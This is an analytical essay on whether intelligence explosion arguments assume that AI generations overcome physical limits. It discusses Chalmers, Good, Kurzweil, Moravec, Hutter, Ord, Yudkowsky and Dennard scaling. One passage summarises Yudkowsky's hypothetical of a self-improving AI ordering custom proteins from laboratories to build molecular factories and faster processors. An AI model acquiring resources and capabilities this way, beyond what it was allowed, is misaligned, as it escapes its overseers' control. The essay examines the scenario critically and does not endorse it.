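# Does the intelligence explosion argument assume that each generation of AI can overcome physical limits?

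## The intelligence explosion argument and where physical limits enter it

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical rapid rise in machine intelligence, caused by AI systems that design systems more capable than themselves. Each new system would be a better designer than the one before, so each improvement would help produce the next. Researchers have debated for about sixty years whether this process could start and how far it would go.

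One of the older objections to the intelligence explosion argument is that computers use energy, give off heat and take time to build. Critics say the argument assumes that each generation of AI will be intelligent enough to overcome the physical limits on building the next. Whether it does assume this depends a good deal on the version of the argument.

### Good's argument and Chalmers's version of it

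The statistician I. J. Good gave the idea its name in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, an essay usually dated to 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

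Toby Ord observes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that the explosion depends on repetition, which Good left implicit. The first machine has to build a second, the second a third, and each has to be better at building machines than the one that built it. Good's reasoning gives some support to the first of these steps but much less to later ones.

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), made the repetition explicit. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++", or superintelligence, for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His argument then has three premises:

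1. There will be AI before long (the equivalence premise).
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after (the extension premise).
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after (the amplification premise).

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so the timetable is loose. Physics poses no obvious problem for the equivalence premise, since human brains already exist. Chalmers bases the extension premise on the idea that people can usually improve a method such as machine learning once it works. Physical limits first become a problem for the amplification premise.

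All three premises include the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a disaster, a lack of interest or deliberate prevention. Chalmers acknowledges in a footnote that a shortage of resources could count either as a defeater or as a sign that the capacity was never there. If shortages are defeaters, no shortage can refute the argument, because its conclusion applies only when there are no defeaters. But a conclusion that makes an exception for every shortage of energy or materials predicts very little, so it seems fairer to treat shortages as a threat to the premises.

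Chalmers supports the amplification premise by induction. AI₁ is the first AI+ system, AI₀ is its creator, and δ is the difference in intelligence between them. The inductive step is that for every n, if AIₙ exists, it will create an AIₙ₊₁ at least δ more intelligent than itself. Enough increases of at least δ add up to superintelligence.

Most of this argument is true by definition. Its substantive claim is that a system significantly more intelligent than its creator can create a system significantly more intelligent than any its creator could have made. Chalmers calls the assumption behind this claim the *proportionality thesis*: increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He regards it as the most crucial assumption in the argument. Physical limits enter here, because even a brilliant designer may be unable to build a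 better system if physics forbids it or nobody can manufacture it yet. The thesis could also fail if returns diminish, so that each gain in intelligence leads to a smaller one at the next step, or if intelligence has little to do with skill at design.

Whether the argument works depends on how intelligence is measured. Chalmers concedes that if it works on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version, perhaps a logarithmic one. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose progress looks roughly linear in Elo ratings (the standard ranking system for players) but is exponential in the odds of beating a fixed opponent, because Elo is the logarithm of an underlying strength score. Chalmers asks that the measure fit ordinary judgements of intelligence reasonably well. He suggests treating δ as a ratio, with superintelligence as some fixed multiple of human intelligence,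 such as 100 times.

He also gives a version that doesn't use the concept of "intelligence". It requires a capacity, such as programming ability, whose growth brings at least proportionate growth in the ability to create systems with that same capacity. It also requires a link between that capacity and the other abilities people care about. This version avoids the dispute over what intelligence is but keeps the proportionality assumption.

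### The speed explosion

A second runaway argument concerns how fast computers run. Suppose that chip designers double processing speed every two years, and that one day the designers are themselves human-level programs running on the chips. The first doubling takes two years. The designers now think twice as fast, so the next two years' worth of work takes them one year, and the doubling after that takes six months:

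2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

The sum never exceeds four, so infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Eliezer Yudkowsky (1996) put the argument in almost exactly these terms in *Re*, a post to a futurist mailing list.

After ten doublings in this series, the designers run about a thousand times faster than at the start. After twenty, they run about a million times faster, and roughly two minutes of the four years remain. To keep to the series, they would have to design, manufacture and install the next generation of chips in one of those minutes.

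The economist Robin Hanson replied the next day, also in *Re* (Hanson 1996), that computer power is not the same thing as smartness, and that Yudkowsky still needed to justify assuming one doubling per two *subjective* years, meaning years as the sped-up designers would experience them. The second objection is serious because the series works only if the designers' thinking is the bottleneck and runs on the chips they improve. Yudkowsky later made a related observation about human engineers in *Sustained Strong Recursion*. He guessed that giving Intel's staff much faster or slower desktop computers would change the doubling time from eighteen months to seventeen or nineteen. According to Chalmers, Yudkowsky no longer endorses his 1996 argument from hardware trends.

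A more careful model was already a decade old by then. Ray Solomonoff, in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), let c be the size of the computer science community, human and artificial together, with c = 1 at the start. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, and R the rate of spending on artificial researchers. He assumed that the community grows as money buys machines, and that the growth rate of x is proportional to the size of the community:

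dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

The constant A is set so that a community of size 1 doubles computing power per dollar every four years. Combining the two equations gives dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R. Because of the c² term, doubling the size of a large community roughly quadruples its rate of growth, and a quantity that grows like that reaches infinity at a definite date. Solomonoff put the date 4.62 years away for R = 1, a rate of spending that would buy the equivalent of the whole human community in one year at starting prices. At a tenth of that spending, the date was about 11 years away, and at a hundredth, about 21.5.

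Solomonoff predicted growth by a factor of at least 100 over the eleven years. He did not expect the infinity to happen because infinities in science, he wrote, usually indicate that the equations are breaking down. He also saw that the weak point was the need for radically new technologies, which had lowered the cost of computing as vacuum tubes gave way to transistors and then to integrated circuits. Several more were in sight, but for those beyond them he had only "a faith based on performance of the past".

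Chalmers distinguishes the intelligence explosion from the speed explosion, stipulating that speed alone does not count as intelligence. If each machine in a series were 10% more intelligent than its maker and took two years to build, there would be an intelligence explosion but no speed explosion. A speed explosion could also happen without any rise in intelligence, if one human-level mind ran on ever-faster chips and got through a subjective year in a month and then in a minute, without ever having a thought that was previously beyond it. Neither explosion implies the other, though each would help the other along. An obstacle to ever-faster cycles can therefore end the speed explosion and still leave slower gains in intelligence possible.

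### Three things the argument might assume

The complaint that the argument ignores physical limits can be aimed at very different assumptions.

On the *unbounded reading*, the argument assumes that intelligence or speed will rise past every finite level. Yudkowsky meant this in 1996 when he wrote that "everything goes to infinity", but hardly anyone defends it now. Chalmers accepts that known physics rules it out, and Ord is not sure that anyone working in the field believes it. The usual definitions don't require unbounded growth either. In his later *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers defines an intelligence explosion as a rapid increase to intelligence far greater than human levels. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad defines the hypothesis he criticizes as the claim that the general intelligence of artificial agents will undergo accelerated growth,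 leading to a discontinuity in human history.

On the *every-barrier reading*, each generation is always clever enough to overcome every barrier it meets. This is close to the previous assumption, but one can be true without the other. Suppose each generation finds some improvement, but the gains are 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, as in Chalmers's illustration of diminishing returns. The improvements never stop, but the total gain never reaches 22%.

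On the weaker *far-enough reading*, AI systems will get past enough barriers to end up far above human intelligence, but there may be a last barrier that nothing ever passes.

Chalmers first states his induction for every n, and with a fixed δ that implies growth without bound. Critics who find a very strong assumption in the argument therefore have a basis in his text. But he goes on to allow the far-enough reading, in which the claim covers only a suitable class of systems and a limited number of steps, perhaps 100, provided that those steps are enough for superintelligence.

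Some arithmetic shows what the restriction buys. Start at human level, let each generation gain 10%, and let superintelligence mean 100 times human intelligence. The forty-ninth step crosses that line. Now suppose physics caps intelligence at 1,000 times the human level. Full steps run out after the seventy-second, so the unbounded reading is false, and the far-enough reading is untouched because the line was crossed long before. If the cap is 20 times the human level, full steps run out after the thirty-first and the far-enough reading fails as well. (These numbers are only for illustration; nobody has a scale on which to measure such things.)

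The existence of physical limits therefore settles very little. To refute the far-enough reading, a critic needs some reason to think that progress will stop or become very slow before AI reaches the level in question. A defender needs more than evidence that today's machines are far from the limits of physics, because that doesn't show whether anyone can build machines close to those limits or how long it would take.

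### Kinds of limit and kinds of improvement

"Physical limits" is a loose phrase that includes *fundamental limits*, the bounds that the laws of physics set on any technology. A standard example is Landauer's limit, the least heat a computer must give off to erase one bit at a given temperature. Greater intelligence cannot lower that figure, though a clever designer might find ways to erase fewer bits.

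*Paradigm limits* are bounds on one technology. Ord notes that even the best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics permits, and he thinks the same may be true of neural networks, the kind of program behind current AI. A different technology might exceed a paradigm limit, but somebody has to find it and make it work, so the every-barrier reading is most open to objection here.

Building and testing also take a *minimum time*. Factories take time to make a chip and experiments take time to run, however quickly the designers think. If the generation time, the time needed to go once round the improvement loop, cannot fall below some minimum, then the series of 2 years, 1 year and 6 months cannot continue indefinitely. Intelligence could keep rising after that, but generations would stop getting shorter, so the growth might not be "rapid", as the definition requires.

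How much any of these obstacles matters depends on what the AI systems are improving. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), which its publisher, Forethought, describes as a rough research note, separates three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI systems develop better training algorithms, better data and other improvements that need no new chips. In the chip technology loop, they do the kind of research and design that people now do at companies such as NVIDIA, which designs AI chips; TSMC, which manufactures them; and ASML, which makes the machines that print their circuits. In the chip production loop, AI systems and robots build more chips.

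A limit on transistors directly affects chip technology, while the supply of energy has more effect on production. The software loop could in principle continue on hardware that had stopped improving altogether, so even a good objection about chips may not apply to the whole argument.

To compare the loops, Forethought measures them all in effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by how efficiently software uses it. Gains are usually counted in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. Suppose a company has enough chips to run 1,000 AI researchers. It increases its stock of the same chips tenfold, which adds one OOM, and finds software that does the same work with a hundredth of the computation, which adds two. Effective compute rises by a factor of 10 × 100 = 1,000, or three OOMs, so the company can run a million AI researchers. With the software improvement alone, it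 could run 100,000.

These would be a million researchers of the same ability as the first thousand. Ord points out that models built on this measure describe an explosion of efficiency, or of labour, and that no one has yet modelled an *intelligence* explosion. He allows that these models may still give a lower bound, since AI systems could put some of that labour into making their successors more intelligent. But he suspects that even with unlimited effective compute, systems of the current kind might remain weak in areas where the quality of an answer can't be cleanly checked.

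## The view that the argument needs only distant limits

The simplest reply to an objection about physical limits is to agree that they exist, as Chalmers does in the opening pages of his 2010 paper. He writes that even in a universe that obeyed classical physics, a finite supply of energy would rule out endless growth. But he thinks human thought is unlikely to be anywhere near the physical maximum, so intelligence could grow far beyond human ability before reaching it.

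His main reason is that evolution produced human intelligence, and it would be a surprising coincidence if evolution had recently arrived at or near the highest level possible. He also expects brains to have limits that other machines wouldn't share, such as the slowness of biological processing. Neither reason rests on measurement, so they make it plausible that there is some room above human level but don't establish how much.

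### What the restricted premise gives up

To keep his argument clear of infinity, Chalmers restricts the proportionality thesis by kind of system, size of step and number of steps.

Chalmers's argument needs only some property, φ, such that a system with φ can always produce a better system with φ, and such that people can build a first AI+ with φ. He gives up the claim that every intelligent machine could start an explosion. Brain emulations, which are computer simulations detailed enough to reproduce a brain's behaviour, might not be able to. Chalmers notes that, past a certain point, emulating a brain better doesn't produce a more intelligent system. Such cases barely weaken his argument, since one line of machines in which each can produce a better one would be enough.

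But successors have to stay within the class, so hardware still matters. Suppose that progress depends on better chips, and let φ be "runs on silicon". The condition fails once silicon reaches its paradigm limit, because any better system will lack φ. If φ instead covers hardware of every kind, the condition holds only if some system in the line finds a replacement for silicon. Defining φ as "able to build a better system with φ" wouldn't help, because the condition would then be true by definition and the whole difficulty would be in showing that people can build the first machine with φ.

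The restriction on size means the thesis has to hold for only one value of δ, the gap between the first AI+ and its creator. Chalmers still has to claim that each full step leads to another full step, but no longer that every tiny gain in intelligence leads to a proportionate gain in the next system.

With the number of steps capped at about 100, further improvement may be impossible at generation 101. Chalmers also notes that if superintelligence means a hundredfold gain in ability and each generation multiplies ability by δ, reaching it takes log_δ 100 generations. That is 49 generations at 10% each, as before, but 463 at 1%. For 100 steps to be enough, each has to bring a gain of just over 4.7%.

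The argument needs more generations if the self-amplifying ability is only loosely connected to the abilities people care about. Chalmers considers a case in which a hundredfold gain in a useful ability, such as scientific reasoning, takes a thousandfold gain in the self-amplifying ability, such as programming. At 10% per generation, that would take 73 generations. A loose connection therefore requires more distant limits.

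These restrictions make the premise far weaker than a claim about endless growth, and far more believable. But within its limited range, it still requires each generation to get past whatever barriers it meets. A single barrier could stop the sequence at step 20, even if physics would have permitted step 49.

### McDermott's two charges

The AI researcher Drew McDermott criticized the step from AI+ to superintelligence in a journal symposium on Chalmers's paper. Chalmers answered two of McDermott's objections in his reply to the symposium.

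The first objection is mathematical. McDermott calls the argument unsound because intelligence would approach a limit if each increase were exponentially smaller than the one before. Chalmers answers that McDermott has overlooked the definition of AIₙ₊₁, which requires a system to exceed its creator's intelligence by at least δ, a fixed positive amount. An endless series of such increases has no finite limit.

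This works, but only by definition. Suppose δ is 10% and the gains are 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on. The second machine is only 5% better than the first, so it doesn't qualify as AI₂. The series had looked like a case in which the premises were true and the conclusion false, but under the definition one of the premises is false, because AI₁ exists and no AI₂ follows.

Chalmers defends the argument's reasoning but leaves open whether its premise, that steps of size δ exist, is true. He accepts that someone could question this premise, but says that McDermott's point about series gives no reason to do so. That seems right, since the fact that shrinking gains converge is no evidence that gains will shrink. Both sides need evidence about how large the gains will be, which the mathematics alone can't supply.

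McDermott's second charge is that the premise relies on "extendible" methods, and that no method is extendible without limit. Chalmers calls a method of making AI extendible if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. He replies that he uses extendibility only for the earlier step from AI to AI+, where a small improvement is enough. After that, he expects systems to come up with new and better methods as they become more intelligent, and doesn't expect any one method to lead all the way to superintelligence.

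The reply corrects a mistake about where extendibility comes into the argument, but I think it leaves much of McDermott's worry in place.

If every method eventually stops producing improvements, a chain of 49 steps requires new methods, each ready by the time the previous one is exhausted. Chalmers expects new methods to be found because the systems looking for them will be more intelligent, but this reasoning comes close to assuming the proportionality thesis again. He admits that he has no "knockdown argument" that superintelligence is possible, and that the success of his case may depend largely on that thesis.

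His fallback is that even if human algorithms are already close to the best possible, greater speed and larger numbers might produce something very near superintelligence. He imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. Five years is about 158 million seconds, so each of those minds would have to run about 158 million times faster than a human one. This is a reasonable answer to a limit on algorithms but a much worse answer to a limit on hardware, because it depends on enormous amounts of fast computation.

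### Reaching the same ceiling sooner

*Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, an online collection of objections with short replies, includes an objection about hardware from Jeff Hawkins, who founded the handheld-computer company Palm and later the AI company Numenta. He argues that a computer able to design computers faster than itself would not lead to infinitely fast computers, or even to computers faster than any that humans could ever build. Improvement might accelerate for a while, but there are limits to how big and fast computers can be, so self-improving machines would reach the same ceiling as human engineers, only sooner. Hawkins adds that exponential growth consumes matter, energy and time exponentially, and that these always run short.

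The reply in the same collection is that physical limits exist but easily allow enough intelligence to transform the solar system. This is an assertion about where the limits are, with no calculation to support it. It does identify the right issue, though, because physical limits refute the far-enough reading only if they are low.

Reaching the same limits "only sooner" could still be an intelligence explosion. Suppose human engineers would need 500 years to build the best possible computers, and self-improving machines would need five. If those computers ran systems far above human intelligence, the five-year case would be an intelligence explosion by Chalmers's definition, even though both cases end with the same computers. Ord points out that speeding up AI research tenfold, with no other change in the shape of progress, would bring a decade's worth of progress every year, along with many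 of the dangers of an explosion.

Hawkins's point about resources is strongest against the chip production loop. It is weaker against efficiency gains, whose limits don't come directly from a shortage of matter or energy.

Ord uses the logistic equation to show how growth can start out exponential and then level off:

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

Here A is the system's ability, K is the height of the plateau, and k is the growth rate when A is far below K. The first term alone would give exponential growth. The second term slows that growth, cancelling 1% of it when A is 1% of K, half when A is half of K, and all of it when A reaches K. The result is an S-shaped curve.

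Suppose that ability starts at 1, the human level, and would double every year if there were no ceiling. The equation then gives these invented cases:

| Years | No ceiling | Ceiling at 1,000 | Ceiling at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 7.9 | 5.9 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 12.5 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 19.6 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 | 20.0 |

If superintelligence means 100 times human ability, growth without a ceiling reaches it after 6.6 years. A ceiling at 1,000 delays this by about two months, to 6.8 years, while a ceiling at 20 prevents it entirely. A model that ignores a distant ceiling can therefore be nearly right up to superintelligence even if it is badly wrong about year 15. Early growth also reveals little about a distant ceiling. In the table, ability after three years is 8 without a ceiling and 7.9 with a ceiling at 1,000, a difference that would be very hard to detect.

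The same idea applies to growth that is faster than exponential. Ord writes the general case as dA/dt = f(A) − g(A), where f is the growth that the feedback loop alone would produce and g is a drag that starts near zero. Growth levels off where g catches up with f. The drag might come from a system running out of possible improvements, or from its own size and complexity, which could halt growth long before the system reached an optimum. Ord also expects a minimum generation time to limit the pace of growth, even if the ceiling is far away.

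### How high the ceilings are

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, largely agrees with Chalmers. He thinks that the laws of physics will probably prevent infinite growth in finite time, but that present computers are extremely far from the limits of what matter can compute. He also thinks that turning the whole planet into "computronium", the best computer theoretically possible per unit of matter, would change the world enough to reasonably approximate a true singularity.

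Hutter describes two ways that computing power could grow toward its physical limits. In an inward explosion, a fixed amount of matter is turned into better and better computers until it becomes computronium, matter that computes as efficiently as physics allows. In an outward explosion, more and more matter is turned into computers of a fixed quality until the accessible matter runs out. Chip-makers already do some of both. Neither process can continue forever, but both could increase computing power greatly before they stop.

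He also warns that engineering difficulties may stop the process well before these limits. The result might be a jump to a faster rate of economic growth, like those that Hanson associates with farming and industry, or something less spectacular. Hutter finds an intelligence explosion on fixed computing resources implausible, even with better algorithms. Anyone who agrees with Hutter should worry more about hardware progress stopping early than someone who expects software progress to continue without it.

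Intelligence may also have a limit that doesn't depend on chips. In a world that contained only games of tic-tac-toe, no player could be more intelligent than one with a perfect strategy, however fast its computer. Chess has a perfect strategy too, which is to search every line of play to the end, but that takes far too much computation, so better programs can only get closer to perfect play.

Hutter's general measure of intelligence is a system's expected success across all possible environments, with simpler environments counting for more. Scores run from zero to one. A theoretical agent called AIXI has the highest score, but no computer could run it exactly. Real machines could therefore keep improving without reaching that score, and their total improvement would still be finite.

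The key question then is where humans are on the scale. Hutter doubts that people are already close to the top but says he can't rule it out. If they are, machines with huge amounts of computing power might be more intelligent than people, but not incomprehensibly so. He adds that a tiny lead could still decide a competition, just as a split second can decide a race.

Ord's list of places where growth could level off is longer, and it includes several that might come well before the limits of physics:

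- Intelligence itself may have a limit. Even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments to learn about the world, could lose a game that was stacked against it, and might be unable to predict chaotic systems.
- There may be a limit to intelligence per unit of resource. The solar system has one star out of about 200 billion in the galaxy. Expansion beyond it would be slow, and the resources within reach would grow only with the cube of time, which is much slower than exponential growth.
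- The hardware paradigm, currently silicon, may run out.
- The algorithmic paradigm, currently neural networks, may run out too.
- Training data may lack what a system needs to learn, such as knowledge that people can't put into words.
- The AI that starts the process may have flaws that stall it before any of the other limits apply.

Chalmers's and Hutter's arguments about distance mostly concern physics and the nature of intelligence, and they give some reason to think that both leave plenty of room for growth. But growth stops at the lowest limit that nobody manages to raise. That limit could be missing data, which a better chip won't supply, or a flawed starting system, which a vast supply of energy won't repair.

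Ord warns that people sometimes picture an intelligence explosion as ending only at the limits of intelligence itself, and then treat the resulting system as all-knowing or perfectly rational. The explosion might level off well below those limits. Two explosions that began with different systems might also end at different levels of intelligence, even though the same laws of physics applied to both.

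## The view that each generation finds a way past the next barrier

Some writers expect that whenever growth meets a limit, somebody will find a way past it. Their main evidence is the history of computing, in which engineers have repeatedly continued to make progress after others predicted it would end. The futurist Ray Kurzweil comes closest to claiming that every barrier will be overcome. Others defend parts of this view, arguing that faster designers get past barriers sooner, or that the barriers usually cited are too far away to matter.

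### Kurzweil's chain of S-curves

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argues that technology speeds up its own development. Each stage supplies better tools for the next, and as a technology becomes more cost-effective, people invest more in improving it. Any single technology follows an S-curve like the one in Ord's equation, levelling off as its method reaches its limits. Kurzweil claims that a new technology takes over near the top of each curve, so overall progress remains exponential.

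Kurzweil plotted 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century by how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy. They used five technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, describes only the fifth. Computing power per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and about every year by the time he wrote. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over.

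Kurzweil's model has two main quantities, computing power per dollar (V) and knowledge of how to build computers (W):

V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

Together these give ordinary exponential growth. He then lets spending on computers, N, grow exponentially too, so that dW/dt = c₂NV. The growth rate now rises exponentially as well, which he calls double-exponential growth. (The solution he prints simplifies to something slower, in which the exponent grows with the square of time, but his equations do give a double exponential when solved correctly.)

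A double exponential is extremely steep, but it is finite at every date. Kurzweil himself says that the Singularity, his name for the steepest part of the curve, only looks infinitely fast to people with present-day minds. The historian Michael Bess, in *Appendix L*, an online supplement to one of his books, takes him to mean that progress doubles in fourteen years, then in seven, and so on, and calls the result absurd. Intervals that halved forever would add up to only 28 years. But if the rate of progress doubles every decade, as Kurzweil's essay has it, successive blocks of progress, each equal to twenty years at the starting rate, would take about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years. The first two intervals roughly fit a halving series, but the later ones shrink more slowly, and their sum has no finite limit. Kurzweil also expects the acceleration to increase, which would shorten the intervals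 but still leave progress finite at every date.

Finite limits are a bigger problem for Kurzweil. He says that computing won't approach the limits of matter and energy this century, but will within a couple of centuries. The curve he fitted to his data gives about 2.5 billion calculations per second for $1,000 in 2000, and about 2 × 10⁵⁸ in 2100. The physicist Seth Lloyd has estimated that a kilogram of matter could perform at most about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. Even at that limit, $1,000 would have to buy about 40,000 tonnes of computer in 2100, so by Kurzweil's own numbers his curve has to flatten before then.

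According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), Kurzweil treats his law as proof that the Singularity is inevitable, and he dates it to 2045. The model can't support that conclusion, because its first equation assumes that more knowledge always brings proportionately more computing power, which is what a barrier would prevent. The succession of technologies is a pattern in the data, and the equations don't explain why another successor should exist.

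### Moravec on where successors come from

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) suggests how this could happen. In the mid-1970s, the finest details on a chip were about 3 micrometres wide, and experienced engineers wrote articles warning that miniaturization would soon end. The details were barely larger than the wavelength of the light used to print them. Each component contained so few impurity atoms that the engineers expected random variation to ruin most components soon. Problems with heat, signal leakage and stray radiation were also getting worse.

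Engineers solved all of these problems, and progress sped up. Moravec says that solutions had existed in research laboratories for years, but the engineers perfecting the existing process had barely noticed them. When that process began to reach its limits, companies moved enormous resources into developing the alternatives. On this account, when a technology nears the top of its S-curve, companies fund a successor that somebody has already thought of.

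Moravec also argues that better computers speed up the development of their successors. During the 1980s, workstations replaced drawing boards and software took over more of computer design. The time needed to bring a new generation to market fell from two years to less than nine months. The doubling time for performance also fell, from two years after World War II to eighteen months in the 1980s and about twelve months in the late 1990s. If the trend continues far enough, it leads to the machines Moravec described in *Mind Children*, which manage their own construction and improve themselves faster and faster without people.

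The 1980s figures fit this explanation but don't rule out others. Moravec notes that the industry was also becoming larger and more competitive, and either change could have shortened the wait. He later turned the argument into equations. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec 1999), he called their central assumption, that each addition to knowledge multiplies computer speed, "surely too optimistic". New knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete instead of adding to it.

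His record as a forecaster is mixed. In 1998 he expected components based on quantum interference to start taking over within about a decade. Instead, chip makers kept using the silicon transistor by changing its materials and shape. He correctly predicted that the industry would find a way forward, but not which one. A supporter of this view can take this as a sign that there are more ways forward than anyone can list in advance. But if each one depends on ideas that have spent years in a laboratory, a much faster industry might use them up before researchers could supply more.

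### Yudkowsky on designers who speed up

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) thinks the key quantity is the return on cognitive reinvestment, which is how much thinking ability a system gains by using the ability it has to improve its hardware or algorithms. He compares it with k, the average number of neutrons that each neutron in a nuclear pile produces. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1.

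Delays also affect how fast growth compounds. In the first nuclear pile k was 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes because the reaction depended on a small share of neutrons that emerged late. With the same k and no late neutrons, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky's fast scenario therefore begins with improvements that need no new chip factories, such as better software or more rented machines. He supposes that by the time these run out, the AI can solve problems like predicting protein structures. It would then order custom proteins from laboratories, use them to build molecular factories, and make faster processors in those factories.

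Yudkowsky's scenario is a small-scale version of this view, since each set of improvements lasts just long enough to make the next set possible. One of its steps has since happened without the later ones. Google DeepMind's program AlphaFold largely solved protein structure prediction in 2020, and no molecular factories followed. This is weak evidence against Yudkowsky, because AlphaFold is a specialized program and he was imagining a general one, but the first step clearly doesn't bring about the later ones automatically.

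Yudkowsky's argument about Moore's law is stronger. He once asked Kurzweil why a graph of computing power stayed on the same trend after a $1,000 computer equalled a billion human brains. Kurzweil answered that superintelligence would keep the trend going. Yudkowsky thinks this gets the causes backwards. Engineers produced Moore's law while their brains ran at a constant speed. If the engineers ran on the chips they were designing, as in the speed explosion, progress should rise above the old trend.

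He repeats the shrinking series from his 1996 post, now starting from eighteen months, but says we might not believe it as a quantitative estimate. He keeps the weaker claim that chip progress should be much faster with accelerating designers than without them. He says it would be a strange coincidence if chips suddenly became much harder to improve just when AI systems took over the research. He also asks whether minds running a million times faster than ours, which would live through a year in 31 seconds, would really need eighteen months to produce their next computers.

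Hanson, Yudkowsky's usual opponent, prefers to extend measured curves and distrusts unmeasured quantities such as "difficulty". Yudkowsky replies with the Lucas critique, an argument from economics that a trend observed under one set of conditions may break when the conditions change. That seems right, but it also weakens the floor, because the old trend depended on more than the speed of brains. Yudkowsky himself lists the exponential growth in Intel's researcher-hours and spending, and if that growth had stopped, the trend might have slowed even with faster thinkers. As Tim Tyler objected in a comment on *Sustained Strong Recursion*, engineers were also using each generation of computers to design the next, so the data already included some of the feedback. Yudkowsky thinks that part was small.

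The same post gives an example of a barrier in which chips stop improving in 2020 and human engineers need ten years to find a breakthrough. Researchers running on computers would still need ten years of their own time, but if they ran 64 times faster than people, only about eight calendar weeks would pass.

Faster researchers can reach a breakthrough sooner, but only if there is one to find. If finding it takes experiments, the wait shrinks only as far as their instruments and robots speed up too. Yudkowsky states this condition about experiments explicitly, and concedes that growth of this kind can stall for a very long time if its output levels off.

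### Hardware, bandwidth and the speed of light

*Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (2011), by the AI researcher Richard Loosemore and his colleague Ben Goertzel, examines a list of possible bottlenecks from the futurist Anders Sandberg. Loosemore and Goertzel defend a claim that is modest by the standards of this debate. They count it as an explosion if AI goes from human level to between 100 and 1,000 times that level, even over a century, and they decline to predict anything beyond that.

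They accept that an AI that needed a supercomputer would start slowly, because companies might build hundreds of such machines in a couple of years but not a million. They expect falling costs to allow more copies, which would help design cheaper hardware, so the hardware shortage would delay the explosion but not prevent it.

They worry little about bandwidth between AI systems, because a research programme divides into many parts and few systems would sit idle waiting for messages. Bandwidth inside a single system could matter more. If every item in its working memory had to connect to every other, doubling the number of items would roughly quadruple the connections. They allow that this might limit how deeply a system could think, but expect systems to get several orders of magnitude faster first.

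Loosemore and Goertzel answer the speed-of-light objection by pointing out how slow the brain's signals are. A fast nerve signal travels at about 100 metres per second, so it takes around 1.5 milliseconds to cross 15 centimetres of brain. Light would cross the same distance in half a nanosecond, about three million times faster. A thousandfold speed-up would therefore still be far below the limit set by light. They say light would be the obstacle only if evolution had produced a biological design whose silicon equivalent was hardly any faster.

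This works for a machine whose parts signal as slowly as neurons do. But the first human-level AI will presumably run on chips that already switch billions of times a second, and its designers will have used much of silicon's speed advantage over brains just to reach human level. The fact that computers can be much faster than brains therefore doesn't show that the second machine can be much faster than the first.

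They make a similar appeal to coincidence about experiments. Laboratories are short of scientists, so it would be odd if they had also reached the limit on how fast experiments can run. It seems fair to say that more scientists would probably find quicker methods. But laboratories normally spend money on whatever is holding them back, so it wouldn't be surprising if they were short of both talent and experimental speed.

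If software proves too complicated to improve, they say, the AI can leave it alone and find hardware with a thousand times the clock speed, the rate at which a processor steps through its operations. They describe faster hardware as the mundane and reliable route. In hindsight, this fallback looks like the worst part of their case, because clock speeds had stopped rising about seven years before they wrote.

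### What happened to the barriers

Clock speeds had risen for decades because of Dennard scaling, a regularity that Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM described in 1974. The power a transistor uses in switching is roughly CV²f, where C is its capacitance, V the voltage and f the clock frequency. If engineers make a transistor 1.4 times smaller in each dimension and lower the voltage by the same factor, C also falls by a factor of 1.4, f can rise by the same factor, and the power used falls by half. The transistor also takes up half the area, so while Dennard scaling lasted, chips could use smaller, faster transistors without giving off more heat per square millimetre.

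It broke down in the mid-2000s because engineers could no longer keep lowering the voltage. A transistor designed to switch at a lower voltage leaks more current when it is off, and the leakage grows exponentially. If the voltage stays fixed, the same shrinkage leaves each transistor's power unchanged and doubles the heat per square millimetre. Intel cancelled a planned 4 GHz processor in 2004. Twenty years later the fastest desktop chips reached about 6 GHz in short bursts, which is 50% faster, whereas the old trend would have made them many times faster. An article from around 2023 in the magazine Asterisk also dates the halt to 2004, but attributes it more to the thinness of the transistor's gate than to heat, though the two explanations overlap because thin gates leak current.

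Chip makers have worked around this barrier rather than removed it, by putting several processors, or cores, on each chip. Extra cores speed up only work that can be divided among them. If 5% of a program has to run in sequence, no number of cores can make it more than twenty times faster. Neural networks happen to consist largely of multiplications that can run side by side, so they suit graphics processors (GPUs), which have thousands of small cores.

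The change matters for the speed explosion, which requires each thought to take less time. Extra cores shorten a thought only if its computation can be split further among them. Otherwise, they allow more thinkers to run at the same speed.

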